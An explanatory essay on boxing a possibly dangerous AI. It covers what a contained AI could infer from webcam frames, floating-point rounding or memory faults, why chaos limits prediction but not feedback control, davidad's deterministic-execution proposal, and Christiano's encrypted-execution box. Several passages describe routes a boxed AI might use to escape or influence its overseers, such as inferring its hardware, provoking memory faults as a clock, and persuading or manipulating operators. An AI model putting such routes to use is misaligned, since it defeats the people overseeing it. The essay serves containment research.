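| The ground exerts a constant force on everything | Constant acceleration, if objects of equal mass fall | Dropping objects of different mass |
| Mass bends space and time, as in relativity | Constant acceleration | Precise astronomy |
| An animator drew the scene | Whatever the animator chose | Details that the animator did not copy |

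A webcam isn't precise enough for these tests. Over a drop of one metre, the Earth's pull grows by about three parts in ten million, and relativity's corrections to Newton's theory at the Earth's surface are around one part in a billion. The early evidence for relativity came from astronomy. Mercury's orbit turns by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory predicts (the post gives an older estimate of 38), and starlight that grazes the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds.

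At the end of the post, titotal reveals that its pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics. The programs that made them contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's, so an AI that "deduced" relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about where they came from.

### Which theory starts ahead

In the replies to *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, the dispute moved from the frames to the AI's prior. One commenter pointed out that relativity also predicts an approximately inverse-square force, so seeing such a force would not favour Newton over Einstein. Any preference has to come from the prior, which usually favours the simpler theory. Einstein's equation fits on one short line for someone who already knows the geometry of curved spaces, and a superintelligence might have explored that geometry for the equivalent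 of many lifetimes.

titotal answered that Newton's law needs fewer symbols and much less computation. The commenter replied that how long a law takes to simulate is separate from how briefly it can be stated. In the end titotal accepted that relativity may be the simplest account of everything Einstein knew, including the equations of electricity and magnetism, but an AI with three pictures would know none of that. The commenter had not been defending the three-frame claim.

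Another commenter argued that the laws are the short part of any hypothesis. To predict pixels, a hypothesis must also specify that there is a camera, which way it points, and that it stands on a planet with apples. The commenters called this part the bridge rules. One reported that Yudkowsky puts the laws of physics at about 500 bits, while another allowed a megabyte, or 8 million bits, for the bridge rules. A learner that penalises complexity equally in the laws and the bridge rules might prefer strange laws that make the picture easy to describe or, at the extreme, a "law" that lists the pixels.

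These sizes are guesses, but a long set of bridge rules need not count against relativity. Newton's theory needs nearly the same ones, and only the difference in length between the two theories affects their relative priors. If relativity takes 100 bits more to state than Newton's theory, and each extra bit halves a hypothesis's prior, relativity starts out 2¹⁰⁰ times less probable. If both theories also predict the frames equally well, that ratio stays the same, however many millions of bits the frames contain. If relativity is instead the shorter theory, it starts out more probable and remains so.

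Yudkowsky's claim, as he worded it, is therefore plausible, but the hypothesis could come mostly from mathematics rather than from the apple. Bernhard Riemann developed the geometry of curved spaces before Einstein needed it, and an AI that explored enough mathematics could have relativity among its hypotheses before it saw the first frame. The stronger claim that titotal attacked fails because the frames do not show which of the rival theories is correct. Even the weaker claim should worry anyone designing a box to contain an AI, because the AI could make plans that would work under several theories, or test the theories when it got the chance, without being sure of any of them.

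Testing a present-day language model could not settle the question, because its training text already includes accounts of relativity. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld, 2025) proposes testing for superintelligence by looking for insights on the scale of Einstein's. Using that test on discoveries people have already made would raise the same problem.

### The ideal predictor

Yudkowsky uses Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff invented in the 1960s, as the theoretical limit on learning from data. It starts with every hypothesis that a computer program can express and gives each a prior probability of about 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the prior. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes's rule and predicts the next observation by averaging the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by their probabilities.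 No real computer can run this procedure, but Solomonoff proved how well it would predict.

Suppose the observations are bits, and they come from some process that a program of K bits can describe. Let p be the true probability that the next bit is 1, given the bits so far, and let q be the predictor's probability. Then the expected total of the squared errors satisfies

Σ E[(p − q)²] ≤ (K ln 2)/2,

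where the sum runs over every prediction the system will ever make.

The proof uses the true hypothesis's weight in the vote, which is 2⁻ᴷ. Because of this weight, the predictor gives any sequence of observations at least 2⁻ᴷ times its true probability. Its total loss is therefore at most K bits more than that of someone who knows the true process, however long the sequence. Pinsker's inequality then gives the bound on squared errors.

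If K is 500, the total is at most 173. On average, the predictor's probability can be wrong by 0.1 or more at most about 17,000 times, even in an infinite sequence. If the bridge rules bring K to 8 million, the predictor might do no better than coin-tossing on 8 million bits, which is more than a third of the data in three webcam frames. The theorem guarantees that an ideal reasoner will eventually predict well, but it does not tell us what such a reasoner would know by the third frame.

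The bound also covers only what the agent observes. An ideal reasoner could predict the apple perfectly and still be wrong about Mercury. But it would learn something about any fact that affected the pixels even slightly. Yudkowsky says a bit carries no information about a quantity if their correlation is exactly zero. Strictly, the two have to be independent, which is a stronger condition. If a number is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with its own square is zero, yet you can tell from the square whether the number is 0.

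### What an AI could learn from its own design

An observer can use the format of the data, as well as what the camera shows, as a clue to who designed it. In *That Alien Message*, people notice that each 32-bit group divides into four groups of eight and immediately guess that the senders see four primary colours. The guess belongs to the picture theory, which they soon abandon, so it shows how easily such clues can mislead.

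An AI with a webcam would receive three numbers per pixel, because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. In the discussion under *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one commenter suggested that an AI could infer from a flat grid of related values that its designers probably live in three dimensions. Another argued that because the picture exists, the world must contain something intelligent that chose to make it and show it to the AI. A third thought the AI would probably find its own design inefficient, which would be a clue to its builders' abilities.

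Bayes's rule limits how much such clues can reveal. A design feature is evidence about the designers only to the extent that other designers would have been less likely to choose it. Almost any engineer might use binary numbers, so their use reveals little. Three colour channels are more specific, but they help only a reasoner that already has hypotheses about eyes. Ordinary software can reveal far more than either. Most operating systems, for example, include a table of time zones that names several hundred places on Earth.

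Anyone who wants to prove that an AI does not know something has to assume that it can read its own code, and has to count the conventions of the hardware among its inputs. An AI cannot necessarily read its own code, just as people cannot inspect their own neurons, but it might find a way.

It is harder to say which facts could be worked out first. A commenter on the story doubted that a video of a falling rock could reveal human psychology, because any number of alien species could have filmed the same thing. Another replied that someone who had worked out our physics could form weak hypotheses about the minds it allows, but would need more direct data to pick the right one. Astronomy offers a partial guide. One of titotal's commenters pointed out that astronomers can tell what a distant star is made of and detect planets from slight dips in its light, but cannot locate an island on one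 of those planets or guess what its inhabitants find beautiful. In reply, titotal said that even those successes depend on many experiments done on Earth.

### Twelve bounces

To carry out a plan, an AI also has to know what will happen next. In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) argues that intelligence often does little to help with such predictions. The essay is part of an investigation by the research group AI Impacts into chaos, behaviour in which small uncertainties grow exponentially.

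Heninger imagines three round posts on a flat, frictionless board, each with a radius R of 2 centimetres and at least L = 5 centimetres from the next. A ball bounces between them without losing speed. He compares two possible parallel paths for the ball that approach a post a tiny distance d apart. Because the post is curved, they strike it at slightly different angles and leave in different directions. The angle between them is 2d/R after a nearly head-on hit and larger after a glancing one. When they reach the next post, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With Heninger's figures, 2L/R is 5, so each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least five.

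Suppose the error starts at 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom. The number of bounces it takes to reach one centimetre is

log(10⁸) / log 5 ≈ 11.4.

The error is about half a centimetre after 11 bounces and 2.4 centimetres after 12, which is more than the radius of a post. Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four bounces (log(1,000)/log 5).

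Heninger's arithmetic is right, but his model is rough. He treats the ball as a point, but a standard pinball is 27 millimetres across, and its size slows the growth of errors. He also ignores the spread in direction left over from earlier bounces, which speeds that growth up. With both corrections, a head-on bounce about triples the error, and an atom-sized error takes 16 or 17 bounces to reach a centimetre.

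Heninger's claim that 12 bounces is a limit in principle is less convincing. He argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from knowing the ball's position more precisely than the width of an atom. But the principle limits the product of the uncertainties in position and momentum, which allows much more precision for a heavy object. For an 80-gram ball moving at about a metre per second, an initial error near 10⁻¹⁷ metres is possible, which gives about 21 bounces if the error grows fivefold with each bounce. Heninger's main point, that large gains in precision add few bounces, still holds, since ten million times more precision adds only about ten.

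The same pattern appears in larger systems. Heninger and Johnson write that after about ten days, weather simulations do worse than a guess based on the local climate record. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay critical of arguments from chaos, puts the limit at two weeks. Better instruments can extend the forecast, but each extra day requires multiplying the precision of the measurements by the same factor. Heninger and Johnson add that averages often remain predictable when particular events do not, though in some chaotic systems the averages also drift unpredictably. Even exact measurements would not remove every obstacle to prediction. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes an idealized pinball machine that can run any computer program, including programs whose eventual behaviour no general method can predict.

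### From prediction to control

Heninger concludes that if you can't predict what will happen, you can't plan a strategy that performs consistently well. Professional pinball players, whom he discusses, seem to be a counterexample. They catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and avoid the part of the table where it bounces unpredictably. He thinks this supports his view, because the players have to stay away from the chaos. But they still perform consistently well, even though the ball is unpredictable among the posts. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments of this kind prove too much, because they would work just as well with "humans" in place of "superintelligence".

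Being unable to predict a system does not imply being unable to control it when an agent can observe the system and act on it while it runs. Suppose a camera locates Heninger's ball to within 0.1 millimetres before each bounce, and a magnet can shift it by up to a millimetre. A bounce turns an error of 0.1 millimetres into one of about 0.5 millimetres, which the magnet then reduces to 0.1 millimetres. The ball stays within about half a millimetre of the intended path for as long as the machine runs. Without corrections, keeping the ball within a centimetre of that path for 100 bounces would require knowing its starting position to about 10⁻⁷² metres.

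Both methods need information, but at different times. Control theorists have proved that a controller can stabilise a system whose errors grow fivefold per step only if it receives more than log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits per step. Over 100 bounces, that comes to 232 bits. A forecaster needs about the same number of extra bits, but must get them all before the first bounce, through impossibly fine measurements. The controller can collect them along the way with an ordinary camera.

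A correction must also arrive before the error grows too large for the magnet to fix, so a fast, simple controller may work better than a slow, brilliant one. Within those limits, chaos can help because it magnifies small pushes. Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed in 1990 that tiny, well-timed adjustments can hold a chaotic system on a regular path. In the early 1980s, NASA engineers used small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft to a comet.

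How much chaos limits a boxed AI depends on its channels to the outside world. If it prints one answer and never learns what happened, it is in the forecaster's position, and a plan that requires a long chain of particular events will almost certainly fail. BoMAI, the agent in the sealed room, would get feedback from its operator in every exchange but none from the outside world until the episode was over. An AI in this position could still choose plans that avoid the unpredictable parts of the world, as the pinball players do. It could also persuade someone to pursue a goal on its behalf, or supply a program that does so, and that person or program could observe events and make corrections even if the AI received no information from outside.

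Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the human brain may protect operators, because it is harder to manipulate someone unpredictable. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) rejects the strong version of this idea, since we can predict some human behaviour long in advance. The remaining unpredictability would help against a plan that depended on one exact reaction to one message. In a conversation, however, the AI could respond to each reply as it came, as a salesman does, without having to predict it.

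## A deterministic program given no data about our world

The AI that watched the falling apple had a camera, so all its conclusions about physics started from data about our world. A designer could withhold such data. In *Side-channels* (2022), David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, argues that designers can keep an AI with a specific task from learning particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry if they meet two conditions.

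One condition is that designers train the AI only on inputs that would be just as likely in a very different universe. davidad's example is a universe whose atoms obey the Bohr model, a 1913 model that physicists have since replaced, and where octopus-like minds made of silicon compounds built the AI. The other condition is that the AI runs as a deterministic program, so that its result depends only on its code and its stated inputs. It therefore gets no clock, network connection or source of true randomness, and its computer uses error-correcting memory. davidad does not think AI laboratories meet either condition by default.

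davidad's claim goes against a common rule in computer security that every computer has side channels, or routes that leak information unintentionally. He accepts the rule for information leaving a computer but argues that it does not hold for information coming in.

| Where the attacker is | How it can change things on the other side | How it can learn about the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the computer | Open the case and alter the memory | Time the machine, listen to it, measure its magnetic field |
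| Inside a deterministic function | Only through the output, or by taking too long to finish | Only from the stated inputs |

A program that only evaluates a mathematical function has no instruments, whereas someone outside it can use any instrument that physics allows. Two plus two is four in Oakland, on a satellite and in the octopus universe, so the program cannot tell from the answer where it is running. Davidad thinks the most such a program could learn about its surroundings is that whoever runs it has at least a certain amount of computing power. He is not sure even of that, since they might skip or fake the steps that need the most computation.

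The argument covers only what the AI can learn. davidad accepts that the output may influence people who read it in ways that are hard to avoid or even notice.

### Why the odds stay the same

Let A be our world, B the octopus universe, and d everything the AI receives, including its code and starting values. By Bayes's rule, the AI should multiply its prior odds of A against B by P(d | A) / P(d | B). If d is equally likely in both worlds, this fraction is 1, and the odds should stay the same. A more intelligent reasoner may calculate the fraction faster, but it will get the same result.

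The result holds even if the AI does not reason by Bayes's rule. Suppose the program turns its inputs into a conclusion z = f(d). The probability of that conclusion in world A is the sum of P(d | A) over all the inputs that lead to z. Every term in the sum is the same in world B, so

P(z | A) = P(z | B).

If the AI writes a correct account of how viruses copy themselves, it would have been exactly as likely to write the same account in a universe with nothing like a virus. The proof applies only to deterministic programs because it assumes that z depends on d alone. If the room's temperature could also affect the conclusion, the two probabilities might differ.

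Comparing our universe with one other can show only that the inputs hide the facts on which the two differ. If space has three dimensions in both, the inputs may reveal this and still pass the test. To hide virology, designers need inputs that are equally likely whatever the facts about viruses are. The octopus universe is a convenient stand-in because it differs from ours in nearly every way.

The inputs also have to be equally likely in both worlds, because small differences add up. Suppose some feature appears in 51 percent of training examples in our world but 50 percent in the other. On average, one example then provides about 0.0003 bits of evidence, and a million independent examples provide about 290 bits, which typically shifts the odds by a factor of around 10⁸⁷.

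Nobody can collect data from another universe to make the comparison, so designers must judge the inputs by their origin. This is feasible when a short program generates them, because an inspector can read everything that went into it, but hopeless for text and video made by people. davidad names CommonCrawl, a huge archive of web pages, as one of several popular datasets compiled without this kind of care.

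### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines this kind of ignorance for computer security and calls it noninterference. Suppose a general and a clerk share a computer, and the clerk must not find out what the general does. The general does not interfere with the clerk if nothing the general does affects what the clerk sees.

Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, restates this for a machine that starts in a state s₀ and changes state with every command. Let α be any sequence of commands from both users, and let purge(α) be the same sequence without the general's commands. The machine is secure if, for every α and every further command a from the clerk,

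output(run(s₀, α), a) = output(run(s₀, purge(α)), a).

The clerk then gets the same answer whether or not the general has done anything. For a boxed AI, the outside world corresponds to the general and the AI to the clerk.

There are infinitely many sequences of commands, so nobody can check them one by one. Goguen and Meseguer reduced the task to checking single steps, and Rushby gives the proof. The designer groups together the machine's states that look alike to the clerk. Two states in the same group must give him the same answers, and any command must take them to states that still look alike. The general's commands must never move the machine into a different group. If these conditions hold for single commands, induction on the length of the sequence shows that it holds for every sequence.

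Goguen and Meseguer say that their approach does not deal with users who infer forbidden information from permitted information, or with faulty hardware. davidad's proposal addresses the first problem with a condition on the data, which is meant to leave the AI nothing to infer from, and the second with error-correcting memory.

The definition also doesn't restrict what the machine contains at the start, since both runs begin from the same s₀. If the general's secrets are already there, the clerk may read them without any interference. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues describe a related property for stored secrets, nonleakage, in *Noninterference specifications for secure systems*. It requires that two starting states that look alike to the clerk still look alike after any sequence of commands. McLean goes further in *Security Models and Information Flow*, arguing that a proper treatment of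 the causes of information flow has to count programs as inputs.

For an AI, that includes how its engineers chose the code. If they tried 1,024 designs on human text and kept the one that learned best, the chosen code could contain up to 10 bits of information about human text, even if the AI never saw any.

Programmers have proved properties of this kind for real software, and computers have checked the proofs. Nelson and colleagues survey several such systems, including seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program that controls access to the hardware). However, all of these systems carry out one stream of instructions at a time, and Nelson and colleagues describe extending the work to concurrent systems, which carry out several at once, as challenging. Training a large AI spreads the work over thousands of processors.

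### Inputs that nearly pass

davidad's best example of safe data is self-play in the board game Go. AlphaZero, a program built by the company DeepMind, learned Go by playing against itself, with the rules but no record of human games. He suggests that this may be why people tend to feel that even an arbitrarily strong AlphaZero would not kill anyone.

The rules of Go reveal a little about humans, because the 19-by-19 full-sized board and the extra points White gets for moving second are human customs. If other builders were equally likely to choose any of 16 board sizes, the size carries 4 bits of information about its makers. Designers could remove those bits by training the AI on boards of many sizes.

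AlphaZero may also seem harmless for reasons other than its ignorance of our world. It can only place stones on a board, and its training rewards nothing except winning. A version given the text of the whole web might still do nothing but play Go. Our confidence in AlphaZero is therefore weak evidence that ignorance makes an AI safe.

davidad's other example is a simulator of slightly flexible solid objects with random shapes, which move according to Newton's laws. An AI trained on it might be useful to engineers, but he says that the potential risk is also greater. The simulator reveals that space has three dimensions and that its builders care about solid objects that obey Newton's laws. It need not reveal any chemistry, since solid blocks might behave in the same way in the octopus universe. But its programmers would have to choose the shapes carefully, because a slight human habit in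 how they draw "random" shapes is just the sort of bias that adds up over a million examples.

### What the arithmetic reveals

A program's arithmetic also reflects decisions by the people who designed its computer. Most computers store fractions and very large numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits and an exponent, so they have to round, and the order of the steps can change the answer. In the common 64-bit format, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 is rounded to 10¹⁶. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

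A commenter on davidad's post based an objection on this. Suppose a program adds up a long list of numbers by splitting it evenly among eight processor cores and combining the results. The rounding errors show how the machine divided the work. The size at which whole numbers overflow shows whether it works with 32 or 64 bits. An AI with enough such clues might guess what sort of computer it is running on and where the software around it is weak.

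davidad replied that binary numbers and floating-point arithmetic are natural choices that builders in many universes would make. He would be slightly more concerned if computers still used ten-digit decimal numbers, as the early computer ENIAC did. Another participant pointed to subnormal numbers, a special format for values very close to zero, as a detail that is less natural. davidad guessed that at least 10 percent of alien computers would have them. By that estimate, their presence tells the AI at most 3.3 bits about which kind of computer it has. He agreed that designers should filter out some codes for invalid results, which vary between manufacturers.

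The reply was that each small decision adds a few more bits, although nobody knows how many the AI needs. If all aliens use the same kind of computer, the AI can attack it with very little information. If their computers differ widely, the number format reveals a lot about which kind the AI is dealing with.

The number format is therefore another hardware convention that counts as an input to the AI. If designers write exact rules of arithmetic into the program, it will produce the same digits on any correctly working machine, so the AI learns which rules they chose but nothing about the chip. Those rules are still a human convention, so they fail the equal-likelihood test by a few bits, but those bits give information about computers, not viruses.

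Rounding is a bigger problem when the order of the steps isn't fixed. Some training methods let each processor add its results to a shared total as soon as they are ready. Which processor finishes first can depend on its temperature or on what else the machine is doing, so the last digits of the AI's numbers could carry information about the room. davidad proposes fixing the order and making the faster processors wait. He says the largest training runs have mostly given up this kind of nondeterminism anyway, because it interferes with efficient communication between processors.

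Blockchains already use full determinism, because many computers have to run the same small programs and agree on the results. But davidad warns that an ordinary sandbox, the software that isolates a program from the rest of a computer, does not provide full determinism. If the sandbox has a flaw, keeping the AI ignorant of the machine is a weak defence, because it can try many attacks.

### How often the hardware fails

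A program may be deterministic on paper while the computer that runs it makes mistakes. Cosmic rays and worn parts can flip a bit in memory, and one commenter said that a single exploitable fault might be enough to open an inward channel. davidad agreed that engineering is never absolutely free of faults, but he thought they would be too rare to matter. He cited a US government study that found 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours, and put the training of the language model GPT-3 at 1 to 3 million device-hours. The expected number of faults is therefore between

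0.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 0.0002 and 20 × 10⁻⁹ × 3 × 10⁶ = 0.06.

From these figures he concluded that an attacker inside the training run would probably get no bits at all through memory errors.

The word "device" may have two meanings here. For GPT-3, it means a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the computation in AI training. In *Memory Errors in Modern Systems* (2015), a study of two supercomputers at US national laboratories by Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues, it means a single memory chip. They report up to 20 undetected errors per billion device-hours with a common type of error correction, which matches davidad's upper limit. Each computer within the two supercomputers had 288 memory chips. If davidad's figures are also per memory chip, and each training device had as much memory as one of those computers, he should have expected between about 0.06 and 17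 faults. This correction is rough because a modern GPU packs its memory differently. Sridharan and colleagues also describe a stronger type of error correction that can repair any error within a single chip.

Hardware corrects most memory errors before they reach the running program. Ferreira, Levy and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, counted about 4.37 million corrected errors in eight months on a machine with 2,592 computers. Errors that the hardware detected but could not correct were much rarer, at about 1,081 per billion hours for each memory module. With 16 modules per computer, that rate would produce 17 to 52 such errors in 1 to 3 million computer-hours. A program interrupted by one usually has to restart from a saved copy. If the program is deterministic, it repeats the same steps and reaches the same result, so the interruption gives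 it no information.

Ferreira, Levy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effects of DRAM Correctable Error Logging at Scale*, describe corrected memory errors as essentially invisible to the affected program, apart from the time needed to record them. They measured these delays with a test program that continuously reads the processor's clock and records unexpected gaps between readings. An AI with access to a clock could detect the delays in the same way, which is one reason to deny it that access.

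The faults relevant to davidad's argument are silent: they change a number without setting off any alarm. Such faults do occur in large training runs. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. Faulty GPU memory caused 72 of them, and Meta attributed six to silent data corruption. At davidad's highest rate, we would expect only 0.4 faults in those roughly 21 million GPU-hours. Meta could count only the corruption it noticed, and some of that may not have come from memory. Designers should expect a few silent faults in a run of this size.

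### What a fault could reveal

davidad had also considered what would happen if the AI did get a few bits this way. He argued that they would be about as random as bits can be, and that no algorithm could amplify whatever cosmic rays reflect about life on Earth.

They would not be completely random, though. In *Feng Shui of Supercomputer Memory*, Sridharan, Stearley and colleagues (2013) found that fault rates differed by a factor of about four between manufacturers of one type of memory. In another type, used inside processors, temporary faults were 20 percent more common near the top of a rack. Altitude matters too, because Los Alamos, high in New Mexico, gets about 4.4 times as many neutrons from cosmic rays as low-lying Oak Ridge, Tennessee.

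Suppose an AI could detect every fault by doing each calculation twice, and its computer was equally likely to be in Oak Ridge or Los Alamos. If it should expect 0.01 faults in Oak Ridge and 0.044 in Los Alamos, whether a fault occurs carries less than 0.01 bits about the location. With a hundred times as many faults, the AI could usually guess the location. It would then know its computer's approximate altitude, which is of no use for virology. By the data-processing inequality, the AI cannot learn more about viruses from the faults than the faults contain, which must be extremely little.

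The argument works only for faults that the AI cannot influence. davidad was confident that the known attacks in which a program reads information from its surroundings all rely on clocks and other nondeterministic functions, which he would remove. A commenter replied that some memory faults depend on how the program uses the memory, so a program might be able to provoke them and use them as a crude clock. The commenter claimed only that nobody could confidently rule out something like this working.

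If it did work, the natural fault rate would no longer limit how much the AI could learn. Designers could reduce the danger by using a computer that does no other work and stores no other data. Even with a perfect clock, the AI could not learn any virology if nothing connected to the machine held information about it, though it might learn something about the temperature or the power supply.

davidad says he would "bet the farm" that a task-specific AI could not learn any virology through side channels if its laboratory made a decent effort at deterministic execution. He wants strong error correction mainly for other reasons. The worst fault he can think of is a flipped sign in an AI's goal, which would make it pursue the opposite of what it had valued.

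### Zero probability

In *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, Noosphere89 (2022) takes davidad's argument further, claiming that if designers choose the data carefully, side channels have "0 probability" of giving an AI any information beyond what people supply. Noosphere89 also claims that this does not reduce performance.

Noosphere89 starts with davidad's sandbox, which leaves only random hardware errors, and then appeals to a no-free-lunch theorem. Under this theorem, no method of learning can predict the next item better than chance if every possible sequence of data is equally likely. But hardware faults don't fit that premise, because their frequency depends on altitude and the memory's manufacturer. Noosphere89 also puts the chance of a hardware error at 1 in 20 billion, while davidad's figures imply between 1 in 5 billion and 1 in 50 million per device-hour.

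If the inputs are exactly as likely in one relevant world as in any other and the computer makes no mistakes, the AI's chance of learning anything is zero. But designers can never be certain that both conditions hold. They may have overlooked a human habit in the data or a flaw in the sandbox. davidad's willingness to bet therefore expresses confidence in such a system more accurately than a probability of zero does.

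The claim about performance can refer to speed or to usefulness. davidad says that a laboratory could enforce determinism with no noticeable loss of speed compared with the best current practice, though GPUs would take extra work, but he gives no measurements. The documentation for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, warns that deterministic operations are often slower, so some slowdown is likely. A moderate slowdown would be a minor drawback compared with the benefit of a proof of what the program cannot know, but a loss of usefulness could be much more serious.

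### What a chip designer has to know

In the discussion of the post, Noosphere89 suggested that human technology was a reasonably safe subject for a boxed AI, and that the human economy might be too. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that this contradicts davidad's condition. He argued that an octopus economy would not resemble ours, that the chemical industry would be different if atoms obeyed the Bohr model, and that the clothing industry would be different if everyone lived underwater.

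Byrnes used the example of designing faster computer processors. An AI would need to know in detail how today's chip factories work, what other tools are available and how compilers translate programs for a processor. It would also need an English description of what counts as a working processor, and preferably a conversation about the trade-offs. He thought only a few extremely narrow parts of this work would be the same in a universe with different physics.

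| Possible input | Just as likely in the octopus universe? | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Random logic problems, each to solve with as few gates as possible | Yes, or nearly | That the builders use logic gates |
| Random circuits to arrange with short wires | Nearly, if builders there also lay circuits out flat | That the builders make flat circuits |
| Measurements of the delay in real wires | No | Properties of real materials |
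| The design rules of a particular factory | No | How finely its machines can print, which is a clue to its methods |
| Compilers with sample programs | No | Human programming habits, and probably some English |
| A customer's description of a good processor | No | Language, prices and what people do with computers |

Removing the words does not make an input safe. A hundred three-digit measurements together contain up to 997 bits, even if nobody tells the AI what the numbers mean. An AI that knew enough mathematics could compare the measurements with the behaviour of many imaginary materials and see which materials fit.

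Designers could recover some of the usefulness by asking for a general method. The AI could develop a program for arranging circuits, using only random circuits to train and test it. People could then run the program on the plans of a real chip without ever showing those plans to the AI. But they would have to trust the AI's program, which could be harmful even if the AI knew nothing about the world.

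Byrnes also argued that an unboxed AI with general abilities could design the chip and the factory, buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Compared with that, he said, nobody could claim that the box has "no performance penalty". Noosphere89 conceded that this might be a big concern but thought it was still worth testing how much a boxed AI could do.

Byrnes's objection narrows the proof's use but doesn't invalidate it. The AI could still do some valuable work, including much of mathematics and many abstract arrangement and scheduling problems. But to work on a particular disease, factory or law, it would need facts about it, and the guarantee would no longer hold for anything those facts bear on.

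### Guessing right without learning

An AI still has its prior beliefs even if we prove that its training data taught it nothing about our world. Suppose two AIs are trained on the same random logic problems. The first starts out believing that twenty accounts of chemistry, one of them correct, are equally likely. The second starts out 90 percent sure of the correct account. Neither learns any chemistry from the problems, but the second can plan almost as well as if it had read a textbook.

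If engineers wrote that confidence into the code, the code fails the equal-likelihood test. But the AI might have arrived at it by pure thought. It could explore many simple sets of physical laws, work out which allow complicated chemistry, and bet that its builders live in such a universe. The proof does not rule this out. It shows only that the AI would have made the same bet in the octopus universe, where it would have been wrong.

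Such luck is much less likely with more specific facts. A coronavirus genome is about 30,000 letters long, and each letter is one of four. If all sequences of that length were equally likely, the chance of guessing one particular genome would be about 1 in 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰. Knowledge of chemistry would rule out many sequences, but the genome also depends on many accidents of evolution that can't be reconstructed by thought alone. The proof therefore protects detailed facts about particular viruses, people or passwords much better than it protects broad facts.

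An AI with no data about our world might guess some facts about human psychology but not others. It could not guess an operator's name or what worries him. But it might guess that whoever built it wants something and is more likely to follow advice that promises to provide it. That guess is simple and applies to almost any intelligent builder, including one with a body and chemistry unlike ours. It could be enough to trick nearly any reader of the AI's output.

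## An AI run under encryption

davidad's guarantee comes from withholding facts, so it lapses once an AI needs to know about a particular disease or factory. An older design lets the AI know almost anything. Christiano (2010), in *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, proposed running the AI under encryption, so that its thinking would have no detectable effect on the outside world. His box leaves the inward channel open and tries to close the outward one.

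Christiano imagines an AI called Hal, which can improve itself and might destroy the world if anybody simply ran it. The designers want Hal to write a "certifiably friendly" AI, meaning a program that an automatic test can confirm to be safe. Keeping people from reading Hal's output would not be enough, because a working computer also gives off heat and radio waves, and Christiano found it hard to say what a superintelligence could do with them. His procedure has five steps:

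1. The designers create a public key for encrypting and a secret key for decrypting.
2. They encrypt Hal's code and data, and a computer runs Hal in encrypted form for a fixed number of steps.
3. They destroy Hal. The computer then runs the safety test, also under encryption, on whatever program Hal has left as its output.
4. They decrypt a single bit, which shows whether the program passed.
5. If it failed, they stop. If it passed, they run the new program under encryption and decrypt only its message.

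### Computing on encrypted data

The second and third steps need fully homomorphic encryption, under which anyone can run a program on encrypted data without learning the data or the result. A toy version of a scheme from 2010 shows how this works for single bits. The secret key is an odd number, say 101. To encrypt a bit m, pick random whole numbers q and r, with r small, and calculate

c = 101q + 2r + m.

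With q = 7 and r = 2, a 1 encrypts to 712. With q = 4 and r = 1, it encrypts to 407. Decrypting c means dividing it by 101 and checking whether the remainder is odd (1) or even (0). The remainders here are 5 and 3, so both numbers decrypt to 1.

Someone who doesn't know the key can still add and multiply the two numbers. Their sum is 1,119, which has a remainder of 8 and so decrypts to 0. This is the XOR of the two bits, which is 1 only if exactly one of them is 1. Their product is 289,784, which has a remainder of 15 and so decrypts to 1. This is the AND of the two bits, which is 1 only if both are 1. Engineers can combine these two operations to build any program that runs for a fixed number of steps.

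But multiplication makes the remainders grow. If we multiply the product by another encrypted 1, with a remainder of 7, the new remainder should be 105. Dividing by 101 leaves 4 instead, so the result wrongly decrypts to 0. In 2009 Craig Gentry found a way around this problem. The computer runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, and gets a fresh encryption of the same bit with a small remainder. It can repeat this as often as needed, but the extra work is one reason the method is slow.

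### Why Hal's thinking should have no effect

The guarantee comes from a proof by contradiction. If an encryption scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key has a practical way to tell one encrypted program from another of the same length. Suppose running encrypted Hal has a 30 percent chance of causing a power cut in the next town, while running an encrypted harmless program has a 1 percent chance. A codebreaker who is given one of the two with equal probability could run it and wait. If he guesses "Hal" when the lights go out and "harmless" when they stay on, his chance of being right is (0.30 + 0.99)/2, or about 65 percent. He can therefore tell the programs apart without the key, which contradicts the assumption that the scheme is secure.

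The same reasoning applies to any effect that someone could detect with a feasible amount of computation. For every such effect,

P(effect | encrypted Hal) ≈ P(effect | encrypted harmless program).

The two probabilities may differ slightly, but longer keys make the difference tiny. The computer still gives off heat and could catch fire. The proof implies only that Hal makes a fire no more likely than a harmless program would.

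In this argument, the power grid and the town perform part of the codebreaking. Hardness assumptions are about computers, so the proof also needs the modest physical assumption that no natural process solves the underlying problem much faster than a computer could.

### What the AI must not know

Encryption hides Hal from the world, but Hal can still know about the world. The proof holds even if Hal knows physics, psychology and the names of its programmers, as long as it does not know the secret key.

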